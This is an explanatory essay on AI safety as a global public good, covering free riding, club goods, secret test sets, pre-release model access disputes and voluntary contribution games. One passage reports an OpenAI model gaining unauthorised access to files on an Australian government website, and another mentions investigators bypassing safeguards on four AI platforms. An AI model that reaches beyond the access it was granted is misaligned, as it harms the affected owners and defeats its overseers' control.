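# Public goods and the limits of voluntary international cooperation on AI safety

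## What a public good is and why voluntary agreements struggle to pay for one

In economics, a public good is non-excludable and non-rival. A good is non-excludable if it is impossible or prohibitively expensive to keep its benefits from people who did not pay, and non-rival if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the standard international example, because a country that did nothing to cut its emissions shares the same atmosphere as the countries that paid to cut theirs.

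Much of AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems, seems to be a public good. When researchers in one country publish a method for detecting when a model is hiding its abilities, developers elsewhere can use it for free, and people who have never heard of the research face slightly less risk. But a government or company that expects to benefit anyway has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Within a country, the usual remedy is a tax, but no authority can tax countries. Most international cooperation on AI safety so far rests on promises that parties can ignore or abandon without legal penalty.

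### Four kinds of goods

A good can be rival or not, and excludable or not, which makes four combinations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the general examples below. The last column adds a case from AI.

| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | General example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve | Computing power in a data centre |
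| Club good | No | Yes | A satellite network | Red-teaming findings that circulate only among members of a group |
| Common good | Yes | No | Ocean fish stocks | A published set of test questions |
| Public good | No | No | A stable climate | Published safety research |

Red-teaming findings are what testers learn when they try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Ten companies can read the same finding as easily as one, but whoever holds it can refuse to send it to an eleventh. If the group publishes the finding, it moves from the club row to the public row, so excludability is partly a choice. The test questions are grouped with fish because anyone can download them, but a developer who trains a model on them spoils them for everyone else, since the model's score then reflects memory as well as skill.

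Blomquist and colleagues class the computing power, money and specialised talent used in safety research as rival and excludable, while the knowledge it produces often behaves like a public good. A company therefore bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety work.

### Free riding, privileged groups and clubs

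The modern theory starts with a paper of less than three pages, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson himself traced its ideas to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. What he added was the mathematics. For a private good such as bread, the total quantity X is the sum of what each person consumes:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

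For what he called a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole quantity:

x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X

Society should keep producing a collective good until the value of one more unit, added up across everyone who uses it, falls to the cost of producing that unit. Someone buying bread, by contrast, compares the price of another loaf only with what it is worth to them.

Applying this rule requires knowing what the good is worth to each user, and users have a motive to hide it. In a passage that *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) reproduces, Samuelson wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Someone who understates their interest pays less and still receives almost as much. Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that this defeats voluntary public finance as much as it defeats the market. Voluntary public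 finance is the older idea that citizens might freely agree to pay for public services, each according to the benefit received. Samuelson showed that a best outcome exists but offered no workable way of reaching it.

Samuelson's definition covered only non-rivalry. The second criterion, non-excludability, came from the economist Richard Musgrave. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Musgrave with the first two-part definition, in 1969, and a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave with the four-way table. For international agreements, exclusion matters more than rivalry, because a non-rival good can still be funded through a membership fee if those who do not pay can be excluded.

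Musgrave had also described free riding in a footnote as early as 1939. When many people pay for a shared service, one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing it, so that person gains and provokes no reprisals. If everyone does the same, the service shrinks.

Suppose ten countries could build a shared set of safety tests that would cost $100 million and be worth $30 million to each of them. The total benefit would be $300 million, so they should build it. No country would do so alone, since it would spend $100 million to gain $30 million. If all ten split the cost, each pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. If one country refuses and the other nine go ahead anyway, each of the nine pays about $11.1 million and comes out about $18.9 million ahead, while the country that refused gains the full $30 million. Each country therefore does better by refusing if the others will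 pay anyway, but if all ten act on this, the tests don't get built and they all lose the benefit.

The result depends on the other nine going on regardless. If they abandon the project when one partner leaves, that partner loses 20 by leaving. In the footnote, Musgrave assumed many contributors, none of whom would react to one person's absence. Only a few governments and companies do most of the advanced work on AI, and they would notice if one of them dropped out.

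Mancur Olson, another American economist, extended the free-rider argument from public finance to groups of every kind in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and made group size central to it. He argued that large groups will usually fail to provide a collective good unless someone compels the members or offers them "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties for individuals based on whether they contributed. Small groups may manage without either. In what Olson called a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to supply some of it alone. If one of the ten countries valued the tests at $120 million, it would pay the full $100 million itself, and the other nine would benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do the same for AI safety, but they caution that powers acting alone may also provoke one another into a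 faster race, which would undo some of the benefit.

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) examines goods that fall between private goods like bread and public goods like national defence. A limited group can share such a good, for example a swimming pool, and keep others out. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but adds to the crowding, and the club is at its best size when these two effects balance. Free riding is no threat as long as the club can exclude non-members. In a later chapter, *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan called the textbook definition of a public good "highly restrictive". Stephen Enke had earlier objected that most things governments provide do not fit the definition, and Samuelson had agreed that he had described an extreme and that most real cases were blends.

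### Voluntary, binding and assessed arrangements

Countries that want to share the cost of a public good can choose among several legal forms, and the word "agreement" covers all of them.

Parties may join, ignore or leave a voluntary framework without legal penalty, though the framework can still be detailed and demanding. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an executive order by President Trump directed US agencies to design a framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, so developers can decline without breaking the law.

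A binding treaty creates a legal duty. States remain free not to ratify it, and most treaties let them withdraw after giving notice. A state that breaks the treaty while bound by it violates international law, and the other parties may demand a remedy, retaliate within legal limits or, where the treaty provides for it, go to a tribunal. A treaty can also attach penalties unrelated to the public good, such as trade restrictions.

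An assessed contribution is a payment that members owe under an agreed formula, not a donation. For the regular budget of the United Nations, the General Assembly sets each member's share, mainly by its capacity to pay. A body funded this way normally rests on a treaty, so treaties and assessed contributions overlap. The treaty makes the duty to pay legal, and the formula sets how much each member owes. Enforcement is still modest. The UN can withhold something it controls, a vote in the General Assembly, from a member that falls two years behind.

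The main arrangements on AI safety today are voluntary:

- Governments have signed declarations at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.
- National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, belong to an international network that compares their methods.
- Companies have made commitments of their own, notably at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.
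- Executives of six US technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits in September 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes as not legally enforceable.

None of these obliges anyone by law to pay for safety work that others will use.

### The argument against voluntary frameworks

Put together, the theory of public goods and the legal form of these arrangements yield a short and rather discouraging argument.

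1. The penalty premise: a voluntary framework's only penalty is to withhold its own benefits.
2. The spillover premise: the benefits of shared safety work reach outsiders anyway.
3. Conclusion: a voluntary framework cannot enforce contributions to that work.

The penalty premise follows almost directly from the definition of a voluntary agreement. Without legal duties, there are no fines or court orders, so the only penalties are expelling a member or cutting off its access. Blomquist and colleagues support the spillover premise, arguing that safety measures protect people well beyond the country or company that created them. Patents and secrecy may restrict new methods for a while, they write, but the knowledge eventually influences practice across the field. If both premises are true, a free rider expelled from a safety framework still benefits from the safety measures its members develop.

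The penalty premise would be false if members of a voluntary framework had other ways to punish a defector. They might cut their own contributions in response, as the nine countries could, but they would then also lose the good they wanted. Customers, investors or insurers might punish a company that broke a public promise. A legislature might also later write the promise into law. Hindustan Times reports that the text of the White House accord leaves this possibility open.

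The spillover premise would be false if members could keep outsiders away from some valuable part of the work, either permanently or for long enough to matter. Published research fits the premise best, but according to Blomquist and colleagues, the expertise and institutional capacity needed to apply it may be rival and excludable for a time. States also have a motive to exclude outsiders, because some safety research makes models more capable as well as safer, and a government may prefer to keep such results from its competitors.

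The argument also has a gap between its premises, which seems to be its weakest point. The penalty premise concerns everything a framework offers, whereas the spillover premise concerns only its safety work. Both could therefore be true and the conclusion still false if the framework offered its members something else that outsiders could not get. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contains such a proposal, for a joint international research project on AI safety. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone and license its commercially valuable by-products cheaply to member states, to give them a reason to join. In the ten-country example, where a member's share is $10 million, a members-only benefit worth more than that would make joining worthwhile even for a country that was sure of getting the tests for free. Whether an AI safety body could produce by-products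 that valuable is an empirical question.

### Funding the work and keeping promises

Discussions of free riding in AI safety often confuse whether enough shared safety work gets funded with whether parties do what they promised. Shared safety work can be underfunded even when every party keeps its promises.

Work can get funded without any promise. A government that wants to know what advanced models can do may pay for tests and publish the results, as the privileged member of Olson's group would. This is consistent with the argument above, which concludes only that nobody can *make* the others contribute. Governments can also honour a declaration in full and still leave the shared work underfunded if it contains no funding commitments. The signatories of the White House accord mostly promised controls inside their own companies. A company could carry out those controls faithfully and add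 very little to the research that others can use.

The two problems also need different remedies. Fixing underfunding takes money or a private reason to give it, while addressing a broken promise first requires someone who can see that it was broken. The problems occur together when the promise is to pay, and the argument applies most strongly in that case.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report on points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, gives a reason to separate the problem of funding safety research from the problem of getting developers to apply it. It states that some prominent AI incidents of the past year were of a kind that researchers had predicted and had known how to mitigate for years, and that market incentives alone did not prevent them. If that is right, the knowledge already existed in those cases, but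 the developers were unwilling to bear the private cost of using it. More research funding would probably not have changed that.

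## Which parts of AI safety work can be withheld from non-contributors

Shared safety work involves several steps, although the spillover premise treats it as a single good whose benefits reach everybody. Someone pays for computers and staff, gets access to a model, tests it, writes up the results and perhaps publishes them, and an AI system may then be less likely to hurt people. Nobody can keep outsiders from benefiting if the system becomes safer, but people can and do withhold several of the things that make it safer.

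### The final good and its tools

Blomquist and colleagues similarly write that AI safety might benefit the whole world, while the technical standards and other tools needed to achieve it "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". They divide the goods and tools into three layers.

The technical layer is the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with testing tools and safety protocols. People can share these without using them up, but unlike clean air, they have to be built and maintained. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding and the ability to govern AI. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether this is a public good in its own right or a tool for producing safety, as medical knowledge helps produce public health. The institutional layer covers governance frameworks, best practices and procedures for responding to incidents. One organisation can copy another's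 procedures without making them less useful.

Blomquist and colleagues argue that the final good can remain non-excludable even if governments keep technical measures private, which seems right but incomplete. If an American developer uses a secret method to make its model safer, a Brazilian whom the model might have harmed is safer too. But secrecy also reduces the amount of the final good, because other developers build less safe models without the method, and Americans share that risk with everyone else.

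The layers are too broad to test the spillover premise, since the technical layer includes both a secret test set and a free software package. The table below breaks the work into smaller parts.

| Part of the work | Rival? | Excludable? | Who can withhold it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and staff | Yes | Yes | Owners, employers and governments | As long as they control the resource, though staff can leave |
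| Pre-release access to a model | Slightly | Yes | The developer or its government | Until public release, or indefinitely if there is none |
| Secret test sets | No, while secret | Yes | Whoever holds the questions | Until someone leaks or publishes them |
| Test software | No | Only before release | Its author | Until release, though later versions can stay private |
| Unpublished red-teaming findings | No | Yes | The tester, the developer or a government | Until publication, or until someone else finds the same flaw |
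| Published research | No | No | Nobody | Authors can only delay publication |
| Lower risk from AI | No | Mostly not | Nobody, apart from some local defences | Does not apply |

The first four rows make up evaluation infrastructure, meaning whatever a tester needs to measure what AI systems can do. Computing power and staff are private goods, but a free rider can benefit from the test results without them, so withholding them hurts only parties that want to run their own tests.

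Pre-release access, permission to test a model before its public release, is only slightly rival. A developer can give several testers access at once, though each uses some computing power and engineers' time.

### Why secret test sets lose their value when published

A model trained on a test's questions answers some of them from memory. This can happen with any published test, even if no one intends to cheat, because developers train models on text gathered in bulk from the internet.

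Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, and its training data happened to include 30 of the 100 questions in a test. It answers those 30 from memory and solves 60% of the other 70, which is 42, so it scores 72. If *m* is the share of questions that the model has memorised and *s* is its true skill, then:

expected score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

As *m* approaches 1, the score approaches 100% regardless of the model's skill. Comparisons between models become unreliable at lower values of *m*. A better model that can solve 70% of such problems but has never seen the test would score 70% and rank below the weaker one.

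The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, that avoids this problem by running models on secret "blind" data in a closed environment. Another reason for secrecy is that some owners of useful data don't want it distributed publicly (NIST, 2026). The programme began with results from a single model and three tests, which concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video. These tests measure how well models do useful tasks rather than how dangerous the models are, so the programme is relevant to safety testing mainly as a working example of the method.

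NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers two ways to take part. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and receives careful measurements of how leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules can participate. NIST says it will protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

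NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard that names each model, dataset and task and gives the uncertainty in each result. A company that contributes nothing can therefore see how the leading models performed, but it can't see the questions, have the models tested on its own data, or help decide what gets measured.

Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes and have to trust whoever holds them. NIST also cautions that scores on its small set of tasks may not carry over to new data. But NIST can reuse the questions on one model after another while they stay secret, and publishing them would turn them from a club good into a common-pool good.

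### Software, findings and the resulting risk

Test software doesn't wear out in the same way. A program that puts questions to a model and records the answers works just as well after a thousand people have downloaded it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away much of what it builds. It released dozens of evaluations in November 2024 and, having already released its Inspect toolkit, began publishing parts of the research software behind its tests in June 2026. AISI could keep its next version private, but it can't take back copies that people already have. Users still need a model to test, though, and the most advanced models may be unavailable.

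Red-teaming findings stay private until someone decides to publish them. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but didn't release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. Six days after the announcement, AISI released its findings, which CEPA describes as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Very few organisations could test the model, but anyone responsible for a power grid could read the warning without having helped pay for the testing.

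Unlike AISI, the US government's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. A government can therefore withhold its findings, even though they spread freely once published.

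A tester can also publish a conclusion but withhold the method. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, did this after covertly testing four widely used AI platforms. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the office disclosed that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards on all four, but withheld their prompts and methods. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers as well as defenders, so doing this kind of safety work properly involves some secrecy, whoever paid for it. A method stays secret only until someone else finds the same weakness, and the method becomes less useful once the developer fixes the flaw.

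Safety research can't be withheld once it is published, and neither can the lower risk that safety work brings. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, Business Standard reports. Better controls at OpenAI, an American company, would have protected Australia even if Australia had contributed nothing to them, and OpenAI couldn't have limited that protection to countries that paid.

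Some protection is local, however. The British government has used advanced AI models in two pilot projects to find and deal with more than a thousand weaknesses in its public services, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Repairing a British server does little for a server in another country with different faults, and a state without access to comparable models would probably find fewer of its own weaknesses. So a government can gain some safety from access to AI that others lack, even though it can't keep the benefits of a safer model to itself.

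### The dispute over the UK's access to new models

A dispute in September 2026 tested whether anyone could withhold pre-release access from a country that wanted it. AISI has no legal right to the models it tests. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister called the testing a "voluntary collaboration" with developers and said AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

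Some developers had withheld access from the beginning. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of British MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused pre-release testing, contrary to an agreement at the Bletchley summit.

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access too. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. He used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended the models for every customer because it was hard to comply any other way. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, written by US senators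 in August 2026, describes the legal authority behind the order as "infrequently used" and criticises the lack of transparency. The government later lifted some of the restrictions. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* treats the episode as evidence that decisions made outside Britain can quickly affect which models are available there.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to a set of US organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Britain's AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, before its public release.

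On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic both launched more models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the policy was justified "because they're American companies" and claimed that it applied to every new frontier model. If so, the US must have reviewed GPT-6 Astra before the British tested it. On 25 September a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request.

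Anthropic's reasons for having already withheld Mythos 5.1 are less clear. In its announcement, the company mentioned "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to American and foreign partners, which suggests that the government had some influence over the decision. Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House so far, but Anthropic declined to comment.

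British officials publicly played down the effect. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit, carrying Bloomberg's report, calls this a reversal of the US policy and cites The Telegraph as reporting that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers for several weeks to "retain" its access, including at a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland.

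How much access Britain lost and regained is hard to establish. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the announcement didn't list every model under test, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. In January they had told Parliament that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The press does not seem to have reported any further change by late November.

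So the spillover premise is false for pre-release access. A delay of a few weeks is enough to do damage, because a tester who gets the model after release can still find its faults but can't help the developer fix them before the public is exposed. The US government and the developers controlled access, and AISI's voluntary arrangements with the developers didn't stop them from withholding it. Britain regained access by negotiating with both.

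The exclusion wasn't a punishment for free riding either. The US asked companies to hold models back from a government that spends far more on public testing than the US does. ABC News puts the budget of the US testing centre at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The US cited security and the companies' nationality as its reasons. Withholding access from a tester reduces the public good itself, because the institute can't publish a warning about a model it can't test, and American power companies lose that warning along with everybody else.

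A voluntary framework could reward contributors with pre-release access only if the developers agreed to grant it under the framework's rules and, in practice, the US government didn't object. The September request wasn't a legal order, but companies that had seen the June directive had good reason to think an order might follow if they refused.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Even when nobody can withhold a benefit, a free rider may contribute to it while pursuing its own gain. Economists call a private gain and a public good "joint products" when the same activity produces both. A developer that makes its model more reliable can sell it to more customers, and the improvement may also protect people who aren't customers. Safety work may also improve a developer's reputation or reduce its legal liability if its system harms someone.

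Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on pre-release tests that would cut the chance of a $200 million damages claim from 5% to 2%. The expected cost of the claim would fall by $6 million, from $10 million to $4 million. If better reliability also brought in $7 million of extra profit, the private gain would be $13 million, and the developer would run the tests without any agreement.

A second round of testing, also costing $10 million, might cut the chance of the claim from 2% to 1% and add $3 million of profit. That is worth only $5 million to the company, so it stops after the first round. If the second round would also have been worth $30 million to people outside the company, it should have gone ahead, because the total benefit of $35 million would have exceeded the cost. Companies acting for private gain therefore do only part of the worthwhile safety work. A stricter liability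 law would make the company do more, but that requires a government with power over the company.

The NIST programme deliberately relies on private gains. A data provider shares a dataset to learn which models work on its own problem, and the public gets a leaderboard. Developers may have similar reasons for cooperating with AISI, since expert testing at the government's expense is useful to them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a British minister telling Parliament that AISI has early access because developers respect it, though a minister defending the institute would naturally stress its reputation.

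Private gains don't motivate companies to do all the safety work needed. The Singapore Consensus describes some incidents as predicted and preventable, yet they happened to companies that already had commercial reasons to avoid them.

Joint products also make safety research harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often need advanced capabilities or produce new ones. A better method for understanding what happens inside a model might help people supervise it but also help them build a more powerful and riskier one, so a state may hesitate to share the method with a rival.

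Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that can be separated from capability research, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms. They contrast it with work tied to capability research, such as research on making advanced systems behave as intended, reliability improvements that raise performance, and methods for supervising AI at large scale. The two groups overlap. Evaluation frameworks appear in both, and they cite interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, both as an example of the paradox and as work that developers could credibly separate from capabilities. Whether a result is safe to share probably depends more on the result itself than on the field it comes from.

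The mixture also allows "safety-washing", where developers describe advances in capability as safety work. A company's stated safety budget may therefore cover a good deal of work that it would have funded anyway and does not intend to share.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing results through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principle of a method while protecting sensitive details. This could help with research that is useful but risky to publish. It would help less with incident procedures and documentation standards, which are easy to share and rarely held back by secrecy. A company has less commercial reason to pay for these because they add little to a model's performance.

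## How much shared safety work is supplied when each state pays what it likes

Economists use a model called the voluntary contribution game to study how much people will pay for a good that nobody can withhold, such as published safety research. Each party decides for itself how much to pay, and everyone benefits from the total. In the standard version of the game, the parties buy some of the good but too little, and often one of them pays for all of it.

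### Ten states and one shared good

Suppose ten states can pay for safety work that all of them can use, such as tests with published results. Each unit of work costs $1 million, and *G* is the total number of units they buy. A state's benefit, in millions of dollars, is:

benefit = *v* × ln *G*

Here *v* measures how much the state stands to gain from safety, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of *G* adds the same benefit, about 0.69 × *v*, so early work is worth much more than later work. State A has a *v* of 100, State B has 40, State C has 20, and seven small states have 10 each.

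One more unit is worth *v*/*G* to a state. State A therefore buys until 100/*G* falls to 1, at *G* = 100. At that point another unit would cost $1 million but be worth only $400,000 to State B, $200,000 to State C and $100,000 to a small state, so these nine states pay nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no state can do better by changing only its own choice. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves under very weak assumptions that a game of this kind has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

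Samuelson's rule for the efficient amount adds up what a unit is worth to everyone:

(100 + 40 + 20 + 7 × 10) / *G* = 230 / *G*

The ten states' combined benefit from one more unit falls to the cost of that unit at *G* = 230, so 230 units is the efficient amount. Voluntary payment supplies 100 units, about 43% of that. The other 130 units would cost $130 million and bring benefits of about $192 million, so the states together forgo a net benefit of about $62 million.

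The gap between the voluntary and efficient totals widens as the group grows. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when the parties are identical, adding more of them raises the efficient total but leaves the voluntary total unchanged. In the example, ten more small states would raise the efficient amount to 330 units, but State A would still buy 100 and the newcomers would buy none.

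### Why the largest state pays

The ten states are a privileged group in Olson's sense, because State A gains enough from the good to supply some of it alone. State A bears the entire cost and receives 43% of the benefit. Olson described this kind of imbalance as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

In Varian's model, the "great" party that does all the work is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, even if another party is richer or more powerful. If State B could do the same work for $300,000 a unit, it would want 133 units (40 divided by 0.3), and State A would free ride. Britain, which spends far more on public testing of AI than the United States does, may be an example, although other motives could explain its spending equally well.

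Suppose the states bought the efficient 230 units and each paid in proportion to its benefit, so that State A paid $100 million, State B $40 million, and so on. Only State A would gain. State B already gets 100 units free, and the extra 130 would be worth about $33 million to it, so it would lose about $7 million. State C and the small states would also lose. All ten states would be better off if State A paid $160 million and the others shared the remaining $70 million in proportion to their benefit. Negotiators who want everyone to join may therefore need the largest beneficiary to pay more than its proportional share.

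State A could instead irrevocably commit to contributing nothing before any other state acts. State B would then buy 40 units for itself. State A would lose about $92 million of benefit but save $100 million, so refusing would be profitable. With this benefit function, this holds whenever the largest state's *v* is less than about 2.72 times the next largest. If State B had a *v* of 30, State A would lose about $120 million of benefit by refusing, which is more than it would save, so it would pay.

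Varian likewise finds that, with two parties, letting one commit first never increases the total and may reduce it. A refusal to pay must be credible, however. If State B expects State A to give in, State B will wait, and few governments can bind their future budgets firmly enough to rule that out. Still, a privileged group can end up with much less of the good than its largest member would buy if it could not shift the burden to others.

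### Why extra contributions may add nothing

Suppose State B decides to give 30 units anyway, perhaps because its leader made a pledge at a summit. State A still wants a total of 100, so it cuts its payment from 100 to 70. State B has spent $30 million and State A has saved the same amount, but the total is still 100 units of safety work. Economists call this crowding out.

Larger gifts also have little effect. If the other nine states paid their proportional shares, State A would stop paying and the total would be $130 million, well short of the efficient $230 million. An agreement that aims for that amount therefore has to set State A's payment as well as everyone else's.

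Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved more broadly that moving a small amount of wealth among the contributors doesn't change the total they give. If two states give 60 and 40, and somebody moves 10 from the first state's budget to the second's, they will give 50 and 50, which is still 100 in total. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) credit the economist Peter Warr with establishing this first, in 1983. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) list a related surprise in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*. When a government taxes the givers a fixed amount and spends the money on the same good, they reduce their gifts by exactly that amount.

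These results need several assumptions, and some of them look doubtful for governments.

When one state pays for safety work, others that benefit may cut their own spending. In the ten-state example, State A's demand for safety doesn't depend on how much money it has. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* shows that the offset is complete in that special case, and also when the contributor itself pays the tax that funds the extra supply. Otherwise it is partial. Suppose State A has a budget of $1 billion and wants a tenth of all available money, its own plus any gifts, to go to safety. Alone it spends $100 million. If State B gives $30 million, the available money is $1.03 billion and State A wants a total of $103 million, so it pays $73 million. State B's gift therefore raises total safety spending by only $3 million.

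Complete crowding out also requires that a contributor cares only about the total. Governments often care who does the work, because running their own tests gives them expertise, prestige and a say in what counts as dangerous. Faias and colleagues describe a similar idea from charity research, the "warm glow" donors get from their own gift. Suppose State A's benefit is 80 × ln *G* plus 20 × ln of its own contribution. State A still buys 100 units when alone, but when State B gives 30, State A cuts back only to about 78, and the total rises to about 108.

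*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the neutrality result also fails if countries take account of how their contributions change the relative prices of other goods, even when all countries are identical. For AI safety, the relevant price might be the salary of a skilled tester, which one large programme could push up for everyone. The economists Barbieri and Malueg found that when the parties have private information, crowding out could be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

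The evidence also suggests that the simple model exaggerates free-riding. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that, under the model, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows, and objected that charity looks nothing like this. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, also by Andreoni, tested whether taxing subjects to fund a public good would fully crowd out their voluntary contributions. Crowding out was incomplete, and the taxed subjects cooperated significantly more, although the model predicted the same total with or without the tax. Laboratory subjects are a weak guide to how finance ministries behave, but partial crowding out seems a safer expectation than complete crowding out.

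Donors can also encourage State A to buy more by subsidising each unit it buys. Suppose the other nine states offer to cover 23% of the cost of every unit. A unit then costs State A about $770,000, so it buys 130 units. Its own bill remains $100 million, and the nine pay $30 million in total and get about $34 million of extra benefit. An unconditional gift of $30 million would have added nothing. According to Faias and colleagues, Varian showed in 1994 that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's contributions.

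Matching doesn't remove the free-rider problem, because someone has to fund the match. If State B offered it alone, it would spend $30 million for about $10 million of benefit. The nine states would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each would prefer that the other eight paid.

### When efforts don't simply add up

So far a unit of work has counted the same no matter who paid for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work this way. The total supplied can depend on the sum of individual efforts, the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, count this aggregation rule among four properties that affect how much of a global public good countries are likely to supply, alongside non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefits spread.

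Varian illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch counts. If several walls stand one behind another, only the highest counts.

The ten states reach quite different outcomes under the three rules:

| Aggregation rule | Voluntary outcome | Efficient outcome |
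|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 units, all from State A | 230 units in total |
| Weakest link | At best, 10 units from every state | 23 units from every state |
| Best shot | 100 units from State A, or 40 from State B | 230 units from a single supplier |

Under the weakest-link rule, the state that does the least sets the level for everyone, so no state can free ride on the others' work. A small state will provide up to 10 units, and no other state gains by going higher alone. Raising the minimum by one unit costs the ten states $10 million in total and is worth $230 million divided by the current level, so the efficient level is 23 units, where cost and benefit are equal.

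The states may also get stuck below 10 units. If everyone expects everyone else to stop at 4, nobody gains by supplying a fifth. Varian thinks it natural to expect the best equilibrium, since all parties prefer it. He shows that they reach it if they move in turn and can see what the others have done. Leading by example therefore helps here, whereas under the sum rule a first mover may use its position to avoid contributing. But Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find several equilibria when each party knows only its own costs, and even the best is inefficient.

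Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. The example doesn't show this because its states are very unequal. If all ten had a *v* of 23, the best weakest-link equilibrium would be 23 units each, which is efficient. Under the sum rule, they would buy 23 units in total when they should buy 230. Inequality creates the weakest-link problem, and helping the reluctant states can reduce it. State A would gain by paying for 2.5 extra units in each of the seven small states, provided each kept buying its own 10. State A would spend $20 million, including $2.5 million on its own extra work, and get about $22 million of benefit.

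Under the best-shot rule, one supplier is enough and any smaller effort is wasted. State A might buy 100 units while the others buy none, as under the sum rule. But the example has another equilibrium, in which State B supplies 40 and State A supplies nothing, although Varian treats the two rules as equivalent. Under the sum rule, State A would add 60 units to State B's 40, but under best shot it would have to pay for a new effort of 100. That would cost $100 million for an improvement worth about $92 million to State A, so it accepts State B's 40 units.

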